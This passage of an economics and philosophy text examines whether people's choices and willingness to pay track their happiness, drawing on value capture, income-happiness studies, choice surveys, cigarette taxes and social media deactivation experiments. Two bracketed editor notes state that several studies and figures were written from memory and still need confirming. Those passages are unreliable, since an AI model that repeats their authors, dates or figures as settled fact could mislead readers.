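The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a more lasting change, which he calls value capture. A person starts with aims that are rich and subtle, or still developing. She enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, which comes to dominate her decisions. For example, she buys a fitness tracker to become healthier, and after a few months she is trying to raise her step count, even on days when a swim or an early night would do her more good.

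Nguyen thinks such metrics leave out so much because a large institution needs figures that mean the same thing to people who know nothing about the individual case. It therefore drops whatever takes local knowledge to judge. In his 2026 book *The Score*, he contrasts these metrics with game scores, which a player can care about intensely for an evening and forget when the game ends. Grades are harder for a student to forget, because employers and universities will use them.

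Value capture causes a difficulty for preference theories that the ice cream experiment doesn't. A student who worked an extra minute for a flavour she liked less could recognise her mistake if someone pointed it out. The woman with the tracker may not see any mistake, since she now judges her days by her steps. She can be well informed and consistent, and still want the steps after careful thought. But the change may have been good for her, particularly if she hardly moved before. Nguyen's argument is based on cases like these, and it doesn't establish how often captured people end up worse off.

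### How much happiness does money buy?

Money is a medium too, though it differs from Hsee's points because people can keep it and exchange it for almost anything. Whether people want too much of it depends partly on how much happiness it brings. Surveys commonly find a logarithmic relation:

happiness = a + b × ln(income),

where a and b are constants and ln is the natural logarithm. On this formula, equal percentage increases in income bring equal increases in happiness, while equal increases in dollars bring less and less. Suppose two people each get a raise of $10,000.

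| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Income before the raise | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Income after the raise | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Percentage increase | 33% | 6.7% |
| Increase in happiness | 0.288b | 0.065b |

The first person gains about four and a half times as much as the second, who would need a raise of $50,000, to $200,000, to gain the same amount. But the second person does gain something, and under the formula more money always helps.

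For some years, many people believed that happiness stopped rising above a certain income. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth used a phone app to ask more than 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments, and found that happiness kept rising well past that level. Killingsworth and Kahneman, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, published a joint study of the disagreement in 2023. The 2010 survey had asked simple questions that most well-off people answered in the same positive way, so it could detect unhappiness but not degrees of happiness. In Killingsworth's data, happiness leveled off at around $100,000 for roughly the least happy fifth of people. It kept rising with the logarithm of income for most others, and rose even faster among the happiest. Killingsworth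 reported in 2024 that very wealthy people were considerably more satisfied with their lives than people on high incomes.

Killingsworth's results are difficult to reconcile with how Hsee and Zhang applied their theory in 2004. They expected people living with one level of wealth to be about equally happy at any level above a very low one, but Killingsworth's richer participants were happier even though each was living with only one income. Income changes what people can do all day, unlike the sales of an imaginary book of poems.

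The differences are small, however. In the 2023 analysis, typical happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. Income doubles about four times over that range, so each doubling goes with a little over one point. At this rate, the raise for the first person in the table would go with about half a point of happiness, and the second person's with about a tenth of a point.

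Surveys also can't show that money makes people happier, since cheerful or healthy people may earn more. Experiments with cash provide better evidence. In 2022, Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn reported on 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000. They became happier than a control group, and the gains were about three times as large in the poorer countries as in the richer ones, roughly as one would expect from a logarithmic relation. In an American trial reported in 2024, people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years had better mental health in the first year than people who received $50 a month, but the difference then faded.

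### Is there a materialistic bias?

Ng argued in 2003 that people have an instinct to accumulate, and that advertising strengthens it into a "systematic materialistic bias". He thought this bias helps explain why societies spend too much on private consumption and too little on public goods, and that economic growth might even reduce welfare.

Ng's claim that people are biased towards money holds if they give up too much for it, even when the money does them some good. A stronger claim is that more income brings no more happiness, in which case wanting it for the sake of happiness would clearly be a mistake. The evidence since 2021 makes this stronger claim hard to defend, except perhaps for unhappy people who are already well off.

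Suppose a promotion pays an extra $10,000 but takes up so many evenings that it reduces happiness by 0.105b, as much as a 10 percent cut in income would. The person on $30,000 should accept, because she gains 0.288b from the money. The person on $150,000 should refuse, because he gains only 0.065b. If he accepts because the raise is the same number of dollars for him as for her, he makes the kind of mistake that people made with Hsee's points.

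To show that people do this, we would have to compare what they gain from money with what they give up to get it. Hsee and Zhang cited one such comparison, in which the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that people who commuted further were less satisfied with their lives, although they had larger homes or higher incomes. If people chose their commutes well, the homes and incomes should have made up for the travelling. This supports Ng, but people with long commutes may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and some may put up with the journey for their children's sake.

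The overearning experiments also give some support to Ng's idea of an accumulation instinct. They show that people can keep accumulating when it does them no good, but they don't show whether the tendency is innate, whether advertising strengthens it, or how strong it is among people who can save what they earn.

Ng also blamed excessive consumption on the effect of relative income, since a person's happiness depends partly on earning more or less than others. This effect can make a society spend too much on private goods even if nobody is irrational. Suppose happiness equals ln(own income) − 0.5 × ln(average income). A woman whose income doubles while everyone else's stays the same gains about 0.69 units. If everyone's income doubles, she gains only 0.35, because half the benefit came from getting ahead of other people. Her willingness to work for a raise that only she receives correctly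 measures its value to her, but adding up everyone's willingness to work for more would overstate the collective benefit by a factor of two.

[Note to the editor, to be deleted: the supplied pages don't cover Birnbaum (1999), Nguyen's account of value capture or his 2026 book, or the research on income and happiness by Kahneman and Deaton, Killingsworth, Mellers, Dwyer and Dunn, and the 2024 American cash trial. I describe these from memory, so their authors, dates and figures still need confirming.]

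## Do people knowingly choose things other than happiness?

A woman who takes a dull, well-paid job may overestimate how happy the money will make her. But she may also expect the job to make her less happy and want it anyway, because it would let her support her parents or reach the top of her profession. In both cases, her willingness to take the job overstates its effect on her happiness. In the second case, though, a better forecast wouldn't change her mind, and she may deny that she is making a mistake, even if Ng's definition implies that she is.

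### What people would choose and what would make them happier

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, looked for choices of this second kind. They surveyed 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. One of the 13 scenarios offered two jobs that differed only in pay and hours. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep on a work night. The second paid $140,000, but its unusual hours allowed only about 6. Most respondents said both which job they thought they would choose and which would make them happier.

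This design rules out bad forecasting as the reason for a mismatch, because someone who wrongly believes that the money will make her happier will name the same job twice.

Across all the scenarios, the two answers matched 83 percent of the time. The table shows the answers about the two jobs, leaving out the 8 percent of students who expected to be equally happy in either.

| Happier with | Would choose | Denver patients | National sample | Cornell students |
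|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Sleep | 58% | 74% | 29% |
| Money | Money | 29% | 18% | 46% |
| Sleep | Money | 12% | 7% | 23% |
| Money | Sleep | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Nearly everyone whose choice didn't match their prediction of what would make them happier chose the money while expecting to be happier with more sleep. People also leaned towards money in the other six scenarios that offered it, where the alternatives included a shorter commute, being around friends, and a trip home for Thanksgiving.

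The students' largest mismatch was over summer internships. Thirty-five percent expected an interesting internship to make them happier but chose a boring one that would help their careers, and only 3 percent did the reverse. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, just 5 percent of those who expected a difference in happiness gave mismatched answers, with no clear direction.

People didn't always give up happiness for a worthier aim. In a scenario where they could go to a concert or do their duty, 12 percent of the Denver patients expected to be happier doing their duty but chose the concert, while 7 percent did the opposite. Temptation seems to explain the first group's answers better than a considered preference for something other than happiness.

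Asking the same person which option they would choose and which would make them happier may suggest that the researchers want different answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between the shares picking an option fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. The survey's design may have produced some of the mismatch, but about two thirds of it remained. Respondents may also have given answers that sounded respectable. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010) responded to this concern in *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, an earlier version of the study. They argued that social pressure would probably push people towards the lower-paid option, and they had found the opposite.

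### What people wanted besides happiness

The Cornell students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. Benjamin and colleagues used their answers to estimate how much each aspect mattered to their choices when the others were held constant. An extra point of expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a 0.46-point stronger preference for an option, on a six-point scale. The next largest weights were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for family happiness and control over one's life, and 0.06 for social status. On these estimates, one point of happiness counted for almost as much as four points of purpose.

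Expected happiness alone accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the students' choices. Adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41 percent. They added more in the kinds of decisions that students considered important. The figure rose from 24 to 37 percent for the internships, but only from 56 to 58 percent for the apple and the orange. The exact weight of each aspect is uncertain, because aspects that came earlier in the questionnaire tended to get larger weights.

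Ng can explain the weight on family happiness as concern for others, which he never called irrational. Purpose, control and status are harder for him to explain unless they stand for happiness that the students left out of their forecasts. A student might take the boring internship because she expects it to make her happier in ten years. Some questionnaires encouraged such omissions by covering only happiness in the few minutes after the choice. But students whose questionnaires covered happiness in life as a whole gave mismatched answers just as often, in 22 percent of cases.

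### How medical students ranked hospitals

All of these choices were hypothetical. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), Benjamin and the same colleagues studied a real decision with large consequences. Graduates of American medical schools rank the residency programs where they would like to spend three to seven years training, and a national matching system uses these rankings to assign them. Students think about their rankings for months, and the rules give them almost no reason to misstate their preferences.

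Benjamin surveyed 561 students from 23 schools after they had submitted their rankings but before they knew the results. The students rated their top four programs from 1 to 100 on nine features, such as prestige and location. For each program, they also predicted how happy they would feel on a typical day and how satisfied they would be with their lives. They then placed each program on a ladder from the worst possible life for them to the best.

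The study estimated a weight, b, for each feature's effect on the rankings and another for its effect on expected happiness. If two programs are identical except that one scores 20 points higher on a feature, the chance that a student puts it first is

e^(0.2b) / (1 + e^(0.2b)).

For prestige, b was 2.5 in the rankings and 0.0 for happiness. The formula gives these chances for five of the features, where 50 percent means that the feature makes no difference:

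| Feature on which one program scores 20 points higher | Chance of ranking it higher | Chance of expecting to be happier there |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 62% | 50% |
| Appeal to the student's partner | 63% | 52% |
| Career prospects | 65% | 54% |
| Social life | 58% | 66% |
| Life seeming worthwhile | 71% | 78% |

The last row shows that a program where life would seem worthwhile had a bigger advantage in expected happiness than in the rankings. So rather than giving up pleasure for meaning, these students seem to have given up some pleasure and some meaning for prestige, their careers and their partners.

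They might have expected prestige to make them happier later, so the survey also included questions about how happy they would be in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers, and after retirement. Benjamin combined these forecasts with expected happiness during the residency, using the weights that best predicted the rankings. Prestige's weight relative to the other features was still less than a fifth as large in this combined measure as in the rankings.

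The ladder came closest to the students' choices. When a student gave two programs different ladder scores, the one with the higher score was also the one she had ranked higher in 80 percent of cases. The figure was 77 percent for life satisfaction and 71 percent for happiness. But the ladder was much less accurate about trade-offs. For the median feature, the relative weight implied by the ladder scores differed from the weight in the rankings by 63 percent. The difference was 73 percent for life satisfaction and 99 percent for happiness.

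A measure can agree with most choices and still get the trade-offs wrong. Suppose a student cares equally about prestige and social life when she ranks hospitals, but only social life affects her happiness. If one hospital is better on both, she will rank it higher and expect to be happier there. Her ranking and her forecast can differ only when she has to trade prestige against social life. Marshall's method depends on such trade-offs.

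Only about 18 percent of the students the schools contacted completed the survey, so the respondents may not have been typical. They also reported their rankings before rating the programs, and some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their choices. That would make the gap between choice and expected happiness look smaller than it was.

### Hours of work

Economists can also compare people's choices with the satisfaction they later report. In *Back to Bentham, Should We?*, Alpaslan Akay, Olivier Bargain and Xavier Jara did this for income and leisure, using a large survey of British households. They estimated how much income people would give up for more free time, first from the hours people worked and then from the satisfaction they reported. The two estimates were similar on average but differed for some groups.

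This agreement suggests that people as a whole don't sacrifice much satisfaction for income when they decide how much to work, although it could also hide errors in opposite directions that cancel out. Where the estimates differ, people may be making mistakes, pursuing other values, or unable to get the option that would satisfy them more. For example, a man who would be more satisfied working three days a week may work five because no employer will offer him three.

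### Satisfaction instead of happiness

Kahneman, who led the revival of experienced utility, later changed his mind about how much people want it. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he wrote that he no longer thought experience alone could define well-being, because the goals people set themselves matter so much to them. In 2018 interviews, he went further and suggested that people mostly want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, and care less about being happy from moment to moment.

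The choice studies partly support him. In Denver, people's choices conflicted with their expected life satisfaction in 11 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for each of two questions about happiness. Life satisfaction also matched the medical students' rankings more closely than happiness did. But the students' satisfaction scores implied very different trade-offs from their rankings, which would not have happened if life satisfaction had been their only aim.

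Even if Kahneman is right about what people want, satisfaction may not be what makes their lives go well. Someone who spends thirty years pursuing a goal she set at eighteen may be very satisfied when she reaches it but have enjoyed little of those years. A hedonist would say she chose badly, while a preference theorist could say she got what she wanted most.

### The experience machine

Philosophers have used much stranger choices to argue that people want more than happiness. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give a person any experiences she liked. In the version Benjamin and colleagues describe, it guarantees her complete happiness for the rest of her life, and once connected she won't know that her experiences aren't real. The argument is that if she would refuse to connect, she can't care only about happiness. Harsanyi's point about illusory achievements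 and affection relies on the same intuition.

She might refuse for other reasons. She may doubt that the machine would work, or feel that she can't abandon her children. She may also have a status quo bias, a tendency to prefer her current situation. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by telling people that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. Most chose to stay when he told them that they were really prisoners, and about half did when he said nothing about their real lives.

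Dan Weijers found a similar shift in 2014. Only about one in six of his students would connect to the machine in Nozick's version. In another version, slightly more than half chose the machine when deciding what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in one.

Attachment to the status quo therefore seems to explain part of the usual refusal, which makes the refusal weaker evidence that people value reality for its own sake. This attachment can't explain why about half of De Brigard's participants wanted to leave, although some of them may have expected their real lives to be more enjoyable. The residency rankings are better evidence in one respect, because the students were choosing between lives they could realistically picture.

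### Why choices alone can't settle the question

Observing more choices may not be enough for economists to distinguish mistakes from other goals. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, showed that choices alone can never reveal which situations make a person better off, even if economists could observe everything she would choose and she never made a mistake.

A person's well-being may depend on the options she had as well as the one she took. Suppose a woman shares her money with a stranger whenever she has the chance. She may enjoy sharing, or she may share only to avoid feeling guilty. The numbers below show how well off she might be in each case.

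| | She enjoys sharing | She shares to avoid guilt |
|---|---|---|
| She can share, and does | 8 | 4 |
| She can share, but doesn't | 5 | 2 |
| She never has the chance | 6 | 6 |

She shares in both cases, because 8 is more than 5 and 4 is more than 2. But having the chance to share makes her better off in the first case and worse off in the second. Asking whether she wants the chance may not help us tell the cases apart, because if avoiding the stranger would make her feel as guilty as refusing him, she will choose to meet him and share in both.

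The example generalizes. Given any account of the woman's well-being that fits her choices, we can pick any situation and add the same large number to her well-being from every option in it. Her best option there is still the best, so the new account also fits her choices, but now this is the situation in which she is best off.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that an outcome is equally good for someone whatever else she could have chosen. Kőszegi and Rabin think this is often reasonable. Their proof implies that choices can't even show that someone is better off being able to avoid a painful early death, though we know this from common sense. They argue that economists who draw conclusions about welfare always rely on some assumption about psychology that choices can't confirm.

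The same choice can result from a mistake or from a goal other than happiness. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of people who move to a wealthier neighbourhood and become less happy because they are now poorer than their neighbours. Of two women who make this move and end up equally unhappy, one may have wrongly expected to go on comparing herself with her old neighbours, while the other may have foreseen her envy but refused to let it decide where she lived.

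Kőszegi and Rabin argue that economists don't always need to know which explanation is correct. If people are less happy when they can move than when they can't, being able to move makes them worse off under either explanation. But this assumes that a measure of happiness captures everything that matters to their welfare. The second woman might say she would rather live by her principles than be happier. If she is right about what is good for her, the difference between her and the first woman matters a great deal.

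### Telling mistakes from other goals

To help separate the two explanations, economists can ask people what they are trying to achieve and what they expect to happen. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest this for investors who trade too often. An investor who wrongly believes she is outsmarting the market has made a mistake, while one who knows that trading loses her money may trade because she enjoys it. In Hsee and Zhang's chocolate experiment, most participants misjudged which option made people happier, which suggests a mistake. Many of the Cornell students, however, explained their mismatched answers by citing family, friends or their long-term careers. People can invent such reasons afterwards, so these explanations are more convincing when other evidence supports them.

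Only 7 percent of the Cornell students said any mismatches in their answers were mistakes, though 23 percent thought they would regret them. Fewer than 1 percent of the medical students said they had made a mistake in their rankings. This suggests that most students in both groups were not making errors by their own standards, but they answered before living with the results. Their later feelings would also be imperfect evidence of a mistake, because people may regret a sensible risk that turned out badly or come to approve of whatever they chose.

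A more direct test is to give people information and see whether they change their minds. If both women learned before moving that they would soon compare themselves with their new neighbours, only the first should reconsider. But sticking with a choice doesn't prove that someone has a good reason for it. Ng's Mr. C, for example, already has all the information he needs.

People may also know the facts about an outcome but fail to appreciate how it will feel. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* in which long-term heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had no craving at the time offered less than those who were deprived, although the dose was for the same future situation. An addict's present craving shouldn't affect the value of a dose on a later day, so at least one group must have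 misjudged it. With that one modest assumption about what people value, economists can identify a mistake from people's choices.

Demand for self-control devices can help identify choices that people don't endorse. Someone who pays to put cigarettes out of her reach presumably doesn't want to smoke them. If she doesn't pay, we learn much less, because she may not foresee the temptation or may find it humiliating to restrict herself. Kőszegi and Rabin propose a test of whether someone foresees temptation. She will choose between candy and an apple later, but she decides now which one will come with an extra penny. If she puts the penny on the apple and then eats the candy, she probably misjudged what she would do.

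Benjamin and colleagues looked for failures of self-control by asking some people which option they would want themselves to choose. In 28 percent of cases, the answer differed from the option they expected to choose. But when the researchers used these answers instead of the expected choices, their main findings about purpose, control, family and status hardly changed. Failures of self-control therefore don't seem to explain why those things mattered.

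Combining several kinds of evidence can make one explanation much more likely. Kőszegi and Rabin cite research by Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that people likely to smoke were happier in places with higher cigarette taxes. Error or weak self-control is a more plausible explanation than a knowing preference for smoking over happiness, because few smokers would say they have that preference and many try to quit. The tax finding alone would fit either explanation. Error or weak self-control is much less plausible for a medical student who ranks a prestigious hospital first, expects to be less happy there, and has no regrets.

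[Note to the editor, to be deleted: the supplied pages don't cover *Back to Bentham, Should We?*, the experience machine studies by De Brigard and Weijers, or Kahneman's later view. I describe these from memory, so their authors, dates and figures still need confirming.]

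## How far can willingness to pay overstate benefit?

When people want a thing more than it benefits them, even a moderate gap can turn a calculated gain into a loss. The gap inflates the estimated value of every unit they buy and also leads them to buy more.

### A worked example

Suppose beer costs 4 per litre and a man can buy any amount. Once he has bought q litres, he would pay up to 10 − q per litre for a little more, but it would benefit him by only 6 − q per litre.

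He buys until his willingness to pay falls to the price, which happens at 6 litres. Over those 6 litres, his willingness to pay per litre falls steadily from 10 to 4, so it averages 7 and totals 42. He pays 24, and an economist using Marshall's method would credit him with a consumer surplus of 42 − 24 = 18. But the true benefit per litre falls from 6 to 0, so it averages 3 and totals 18, which leaves him 6 worse off than if he had bought no beer.

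He would do best to stop at 2 litres, where the benefit of a little more equals the price of 4. A tax of 4 per litre would lead him to stop there by raising the price to 8.

| | No tax | Tax of 4, revenue returned |
|---|---|---|
| Litres bought | 6 | 2 |
| Willingness to pay for them | 42 | 18 |
| True benefit | 18 | 10 |
| Cost after any refund | 24 | 8 |
| Surplus by Marshall's method | 18 | 10 |
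| True gain or loss | −6 | 2 |

The refund is essential because, with the tax, he pays 16 for beer that is worth 10 to him, so he still loses 6 until the government returns the 8 it collected. The government also has to return the money to the public in equal shares, however much each person drinks, because a refund that rose with drinking would cancel out the tax. An economist who relied on willingness to pay would conclude that the tax cost him 8, when he gained 8.

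The 4 per litre that he overlooks is what economists call an internality, a cost that people impose on themselves and ignore when they choose. An externality, by contrast, is a cost they impose on others. A tax of 4 per litre makes him buy the amount he would buy if he took the internality into account.

Now suppose half the customers overlook no cost, so beer really is worth 10 − q to them. The tax makes each of them 8 worse off, which cancels the other customers' gains. A tax of 2 would work better. Everyone would buy 4 litres, and the customers who overlook a cost would gain 6 each while the rest would lose 2 each. But both groups buy the same amounts at every price, so an economist can't tell from sales figures how many people are in each.

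### Smoking as a consistent plan

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued that even addiction could result from a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. In their theory, past smoking affects how much a person gains from smoking now. Leicester and Levell (2016), in *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being*, described a common version, in which a smoker carries an "addiction stock" from one period to the next:

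next period's stock = (1 − d) × (this period's stock + this period's smoking),

where d is the share that fades each period. If d is one half, someone who starts smoking 10 cigarettes a day has a stock of 5 after the first day, 7.5 after the second and 8.75 after the third, rising towards 10. A larger stock makes her worse off overall, but it also makes the next cigarette more valuable to her. A rational addict foresees both effects and smokes only if the whole plan is worth it.

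The theory implies that people will quit strong addictions cold turkey and respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones. It also implies that a cigarette tax can't benefit the smoker, leaving aside what the government does with the revenue, because if smoking less would make her better off, she would already be doing so. On this view, the only reason to tax her is the harm she does to other people.

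If smokers plan ahead, they should react to the prices they expect. Gruber and Kőszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that the earlier evidence for this was fragile, so they looked at periods when American states had passed a tax increase that hadn't yet taken effect. Cigarette consumption fell before the tax rose, which suggests that smokers do look ahead. Some may look ahead more than others, since Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly.

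But people can look ahead and still fail to follow their plans. Economists often describe this by supposing that people multiply everything in the future by an extra factor, β, which is less than 1. Suppose that a cigarette gives a woman 6 units of pleasure now and 10 units of harm years later, and that β is one half. On Monday, both the pleasure and the harm of smoking on Tuesday are in the future, so she counts them as 3 and 5 and plans not to smoke. On Tuesday, the pleasure is immediate and counts as 6, while the harm still counts as 5, so she smokes.

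If a tax adds 2 units to the cost of the cigarette on Tuesday, the pleasure is worth only 4 units after the tax, and she sticks to her plan. She pays no tax and avoids a net loss of 4 units. If she had realised on Monday that she would be tempted, she would have been glad to know about the tax.

The internality in smoking could be large. Gruber and Kőszegi estimated that a pack of cigarettes does over $35 of harm to the smoker through earlier death alone. This total includes any harm that smokers already take into account, but a smoker who ignored only a tenth of it would overlook $3.50 a pack. Gruber and Kőszegi calculated that the best tax would be well over $1 a pack, on top of any tax for harm to others. The $35 is itself partly a preference-based measure, since economists usually infer the value of a life from the extra pay people accept for dangerous work.

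### Do cigarette taxes make smokers happier?

People usually smoke less when the price rises, whether or not they have trouble with self-control, so a fall in smoking can't show whether a tax helped them. In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, Gruber and Mullainathan (2002) looked at happiness instead. They used surveys of about 36,000 Americans and 100,000 Canadians, taken over many years in which states and provinces changed their cigarette taxes at different times.

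They used characteristics such as age, sex, education and income to estimate how likely each person was to smoke, then tested whether likely smokers became happier relative to other people when taxes rose. They couldn't just compare smokers with non-smokers, because a tax makes some people quit and so changes who the smokers are.

Gruber and Mullainathan found that higher cigarette taxes made likely smokers happier in both the United States and Canada. Relative to someone with no predicted chance of smoking, each extra cent of tax reduced a predicted smoker's chance of being unhappy by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 points in Canada. The effect hardly changed when they included taxes on beer and petrol, so likely smokers don't seem to have been happier just because of how governments spent their tax revenue. They also found little sign that the result came from smokers'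 spouses, who might benefit from breathing less smoke. In the version published in 2005, they concluded that the effects of cigarette taxes were far more complex than simple rational models might predict.

The effects are suspiciously large. A tax of 50 cents a pack in the United States would reduce unhappiness among predicted smokers about as much as moving from the poorest quarter of households to the richest. If the relation were linear, reducing smoking by 60 percent would eliminate unhappiness among American smokers. Gruber and Mullainathan replied that smoking does many smokers a lot of harm, but nobody would expect quitting to cure unhappiness caused by divorce or unemployment.

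Even a correct estimate wouldn't fully rule out rational addiction. A rational smoker who cuts down because of a tax suffers at first but may be happier later, once her addiction has faded. She could then report being happier in a survey even though the tax made her life as a whole worse by her own reckoning. The Canadian samples were large enough to measure changes from one survey to the next, and likely smokers became less unhappy over these shorter periods too. But the surveys were usually at least a year apart, which may be long enough to get over quitting.

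### Later tests

Leicester and Levell followed the same British people from 1991 to 2008 and could see which of them had actually smoked. When the tax on a pack rose by £1, the well-being of people who had smoked in 1991 rose by about 0.14 points on a 0-to-36 scale, relative to the others. That is less than 3 percent of a standard deviation, which is much more believable than the North American estimates. A ban on smoking in public places had no clear effect.

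The estimated gain for smokers is relative to non-smokers. In the same analysis, the estimated effect of a £1 tax on non-smokers was a fall of almost a full point, which implies a fall of about 0.84 for smokers. The estimate for non-smokers is very imprecise, and there is no obvious reason for a cigarette tax to make them so much less happy. But if we don't know how non-smokers' well-being would have changed without the tax, we can't say whether smokers became better off or just saw their well-being fall by less than non-smokers' did.

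A much larger study, *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2015), reached the opposite conclusion about taxes. It used surveys of 629,930 people in 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011, and estimated each person's chance of smoking as Gruber and Mullainathan had. For someone certain to smoke, a 50 percent rise in cigarette prices was associated with a fall of about 0.09 points in life satisfaction on a four-point scale. Among smokers who wanted to quit, higher prices were also associated with lower satisfaction, though bans on smoking in public places were associated with higher satisfaction.

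This pattern makes sense if cues trigger smoking, as the neuroscience of wanting suggests. A higher price would then cost a smoker money without helping her resist a craving, while a ban would keep her from seeing other people's lit cigarettes.

Odermatt and Stutzer suggested that Gruber and Mullainathan may have gone wrong by leaving out smoking bans and other policies introduced alongside taxes. When they tried statistical models closer to Gruber and Mullainathan's North American one, they still found no benefit to smokers from higher taxes. American evidence is also mixed. They cited a study by Abel Brodeur in which higher taxes affected smokers' satisfaction no differently from other people's. *Do Cigarette Taxes and Smoke-Free Air Laws Affect Subjective Well-Being?*, a preliminary conference paper using data from 2005 to 2010, found lower satisfaction among smokers who faced higher taxes.

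These negative results don't show that cigarettes are worth what smokers pay for them. In Odermatt and Stutzer's data, people in places with higher prices weren't clearly less likely to smoke. If smokers don't cut down, a tax takes their money without showing whether smoking less would have made them happier. Surveys of smokers also miss most of the benefit from the tax revenue, since the government spends it on everyone. The man in the beer example was no better off until he received his refund, even though the tax had stopped him from buying 4 litres that would have done him more harm than good.

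### Paying people to leave Facebook

Unlike with cigarette taxes, researchers can run a randomized experiment on app use by paying some people to stop. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,844 American Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They then had a random subset deactivate and checked that those users complied.

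People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and reported higher subjective well-being. So they had asked for money to give up something that, on average, made them feel slightly worse. Some may have wanted Facebook for the news or to keep in touch with people, in which case the payment they asked for measured something other than its effect on their happiness.

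According to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, after the four weeks people asked for 14 percent less money to deactivate Facebook again. If they had learned what Facebook was worth to them, a person who first asked for $100 should have asked for $86, and the original figure was about 16 percent too high. But they may also have lost the habit or found other ways to spend their evenings. In that case, their first answers could have been correct, because Facebook would have been worth more to them before they changed.

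Allcott and colleagues noted that even the lower valuations implied a substantial consumer surplus. On this evidence, willingness to pay modestly overstates Facebook's value. The experiment can't show whether people would have revised their valuations further after a year away.

A larger pair of experiments measured how leaving Facebook or Instagram affected people's feelings. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave one of the platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 American election and compared them with people who left for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.060 would move a person from the median to just above the 52nd percentile. The Facebook effect seemed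 to come mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but the researchers described these comparisons as exploratory. The benefits of leaving may also have been unusually large because the experiments took place just before an election.

### Habit and self-control

People may use an app too much out of habit or because they lack self-control. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They temporarily paid some people to use social media less, and those people continued to use it less after the payments ended. This suggests that social media are habit-forming. They also let some people limit their own future screen time, which reduced use substantially and suggests that those people had trouble with self-control.

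Forming a habit can be a sensible choice. A person may start piano lessons because playing today makes her more likely to enjoy it tomorrow, and Becker and Murphy's rational addict also forms habits knowingly. But the participants in the experiment seemed to pay little attention to how today's use would affect tomorrow's, and to be only partly aware of their self-control problems. According to SIEPR's *Hooked on your smartphone?*, people who could set limits also reported benefits, such as being less likely to lose sleep because of their phones.

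Using a model of these behaviours, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. In a 2026 policy brief for the Hamilton Project, they put the share at about a third and recommended policies that would help people act on their long-run preferences. The brief appears to restate the earlier estimate, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

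An economist might expect that, if 31 percent of use is excessive, consumer surplus is also about 31 percent too high. The error could be twice that. Suppose that willingness to pay falls in a straight line, as it did for beer, and that the internality is the same for every unit. If a person buys q units and each unit lowers her willingness to pay by 1, her apparent surplus is q²/2. For self-control problems to cause 31 percent of her use, the internality must be 0.31q on each unit, or 0.31q² altogether. That is 62 percent of the apparent surplus. If the excess were more than half of her use, the whole surplus would disappear. (It was two thirds for the man buying beer, who lost 6.)

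This calculation is an illustration, and real demand for social media may not follow a straight line. The 31 percent also depends on the researchers' model and on treating people's advance plans as better evidence of their interests than what they do in the moment. That seems right for someone who loses sleep because she is on her phone. But a person can also plan too strictly and later be glad she stayed up talking to a friend.

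### When nobody wants to leave alone

Willingness to pay can overstate an app's value even when every user has perfect self-control. Suppose a student's friends all use an app that none of them much likes. The invented figures below show her well-being relative to a world where nobody uses the app.

| | Her friends use the app | Her friends don't use it |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −2 | −1 |
| She doesn't use it | −7 | 0 |

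While her friends use the app, she is right to use it too, because she would otherwise be left out. She would need to receive 5 units to give it up alone. If an economist adds up that amount for 1,000 students in her position, the app appears to produce a benefit of 5,000 units. But each student would be 2 units better off if nobody used it, and would pay up to that much for everyone, herself included, to leave. The app therefore makes the students 2,000 units worse off in total.

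*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with college students who used TikTok and Instagram and had real incentives to answer honestly. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, both platforms benefited the students. When the measure included the harm that the platforms do to people who don't use them, the benefit became a loss. The paper also reports that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist, and that many would pay for everyone, themselves included, to leave.

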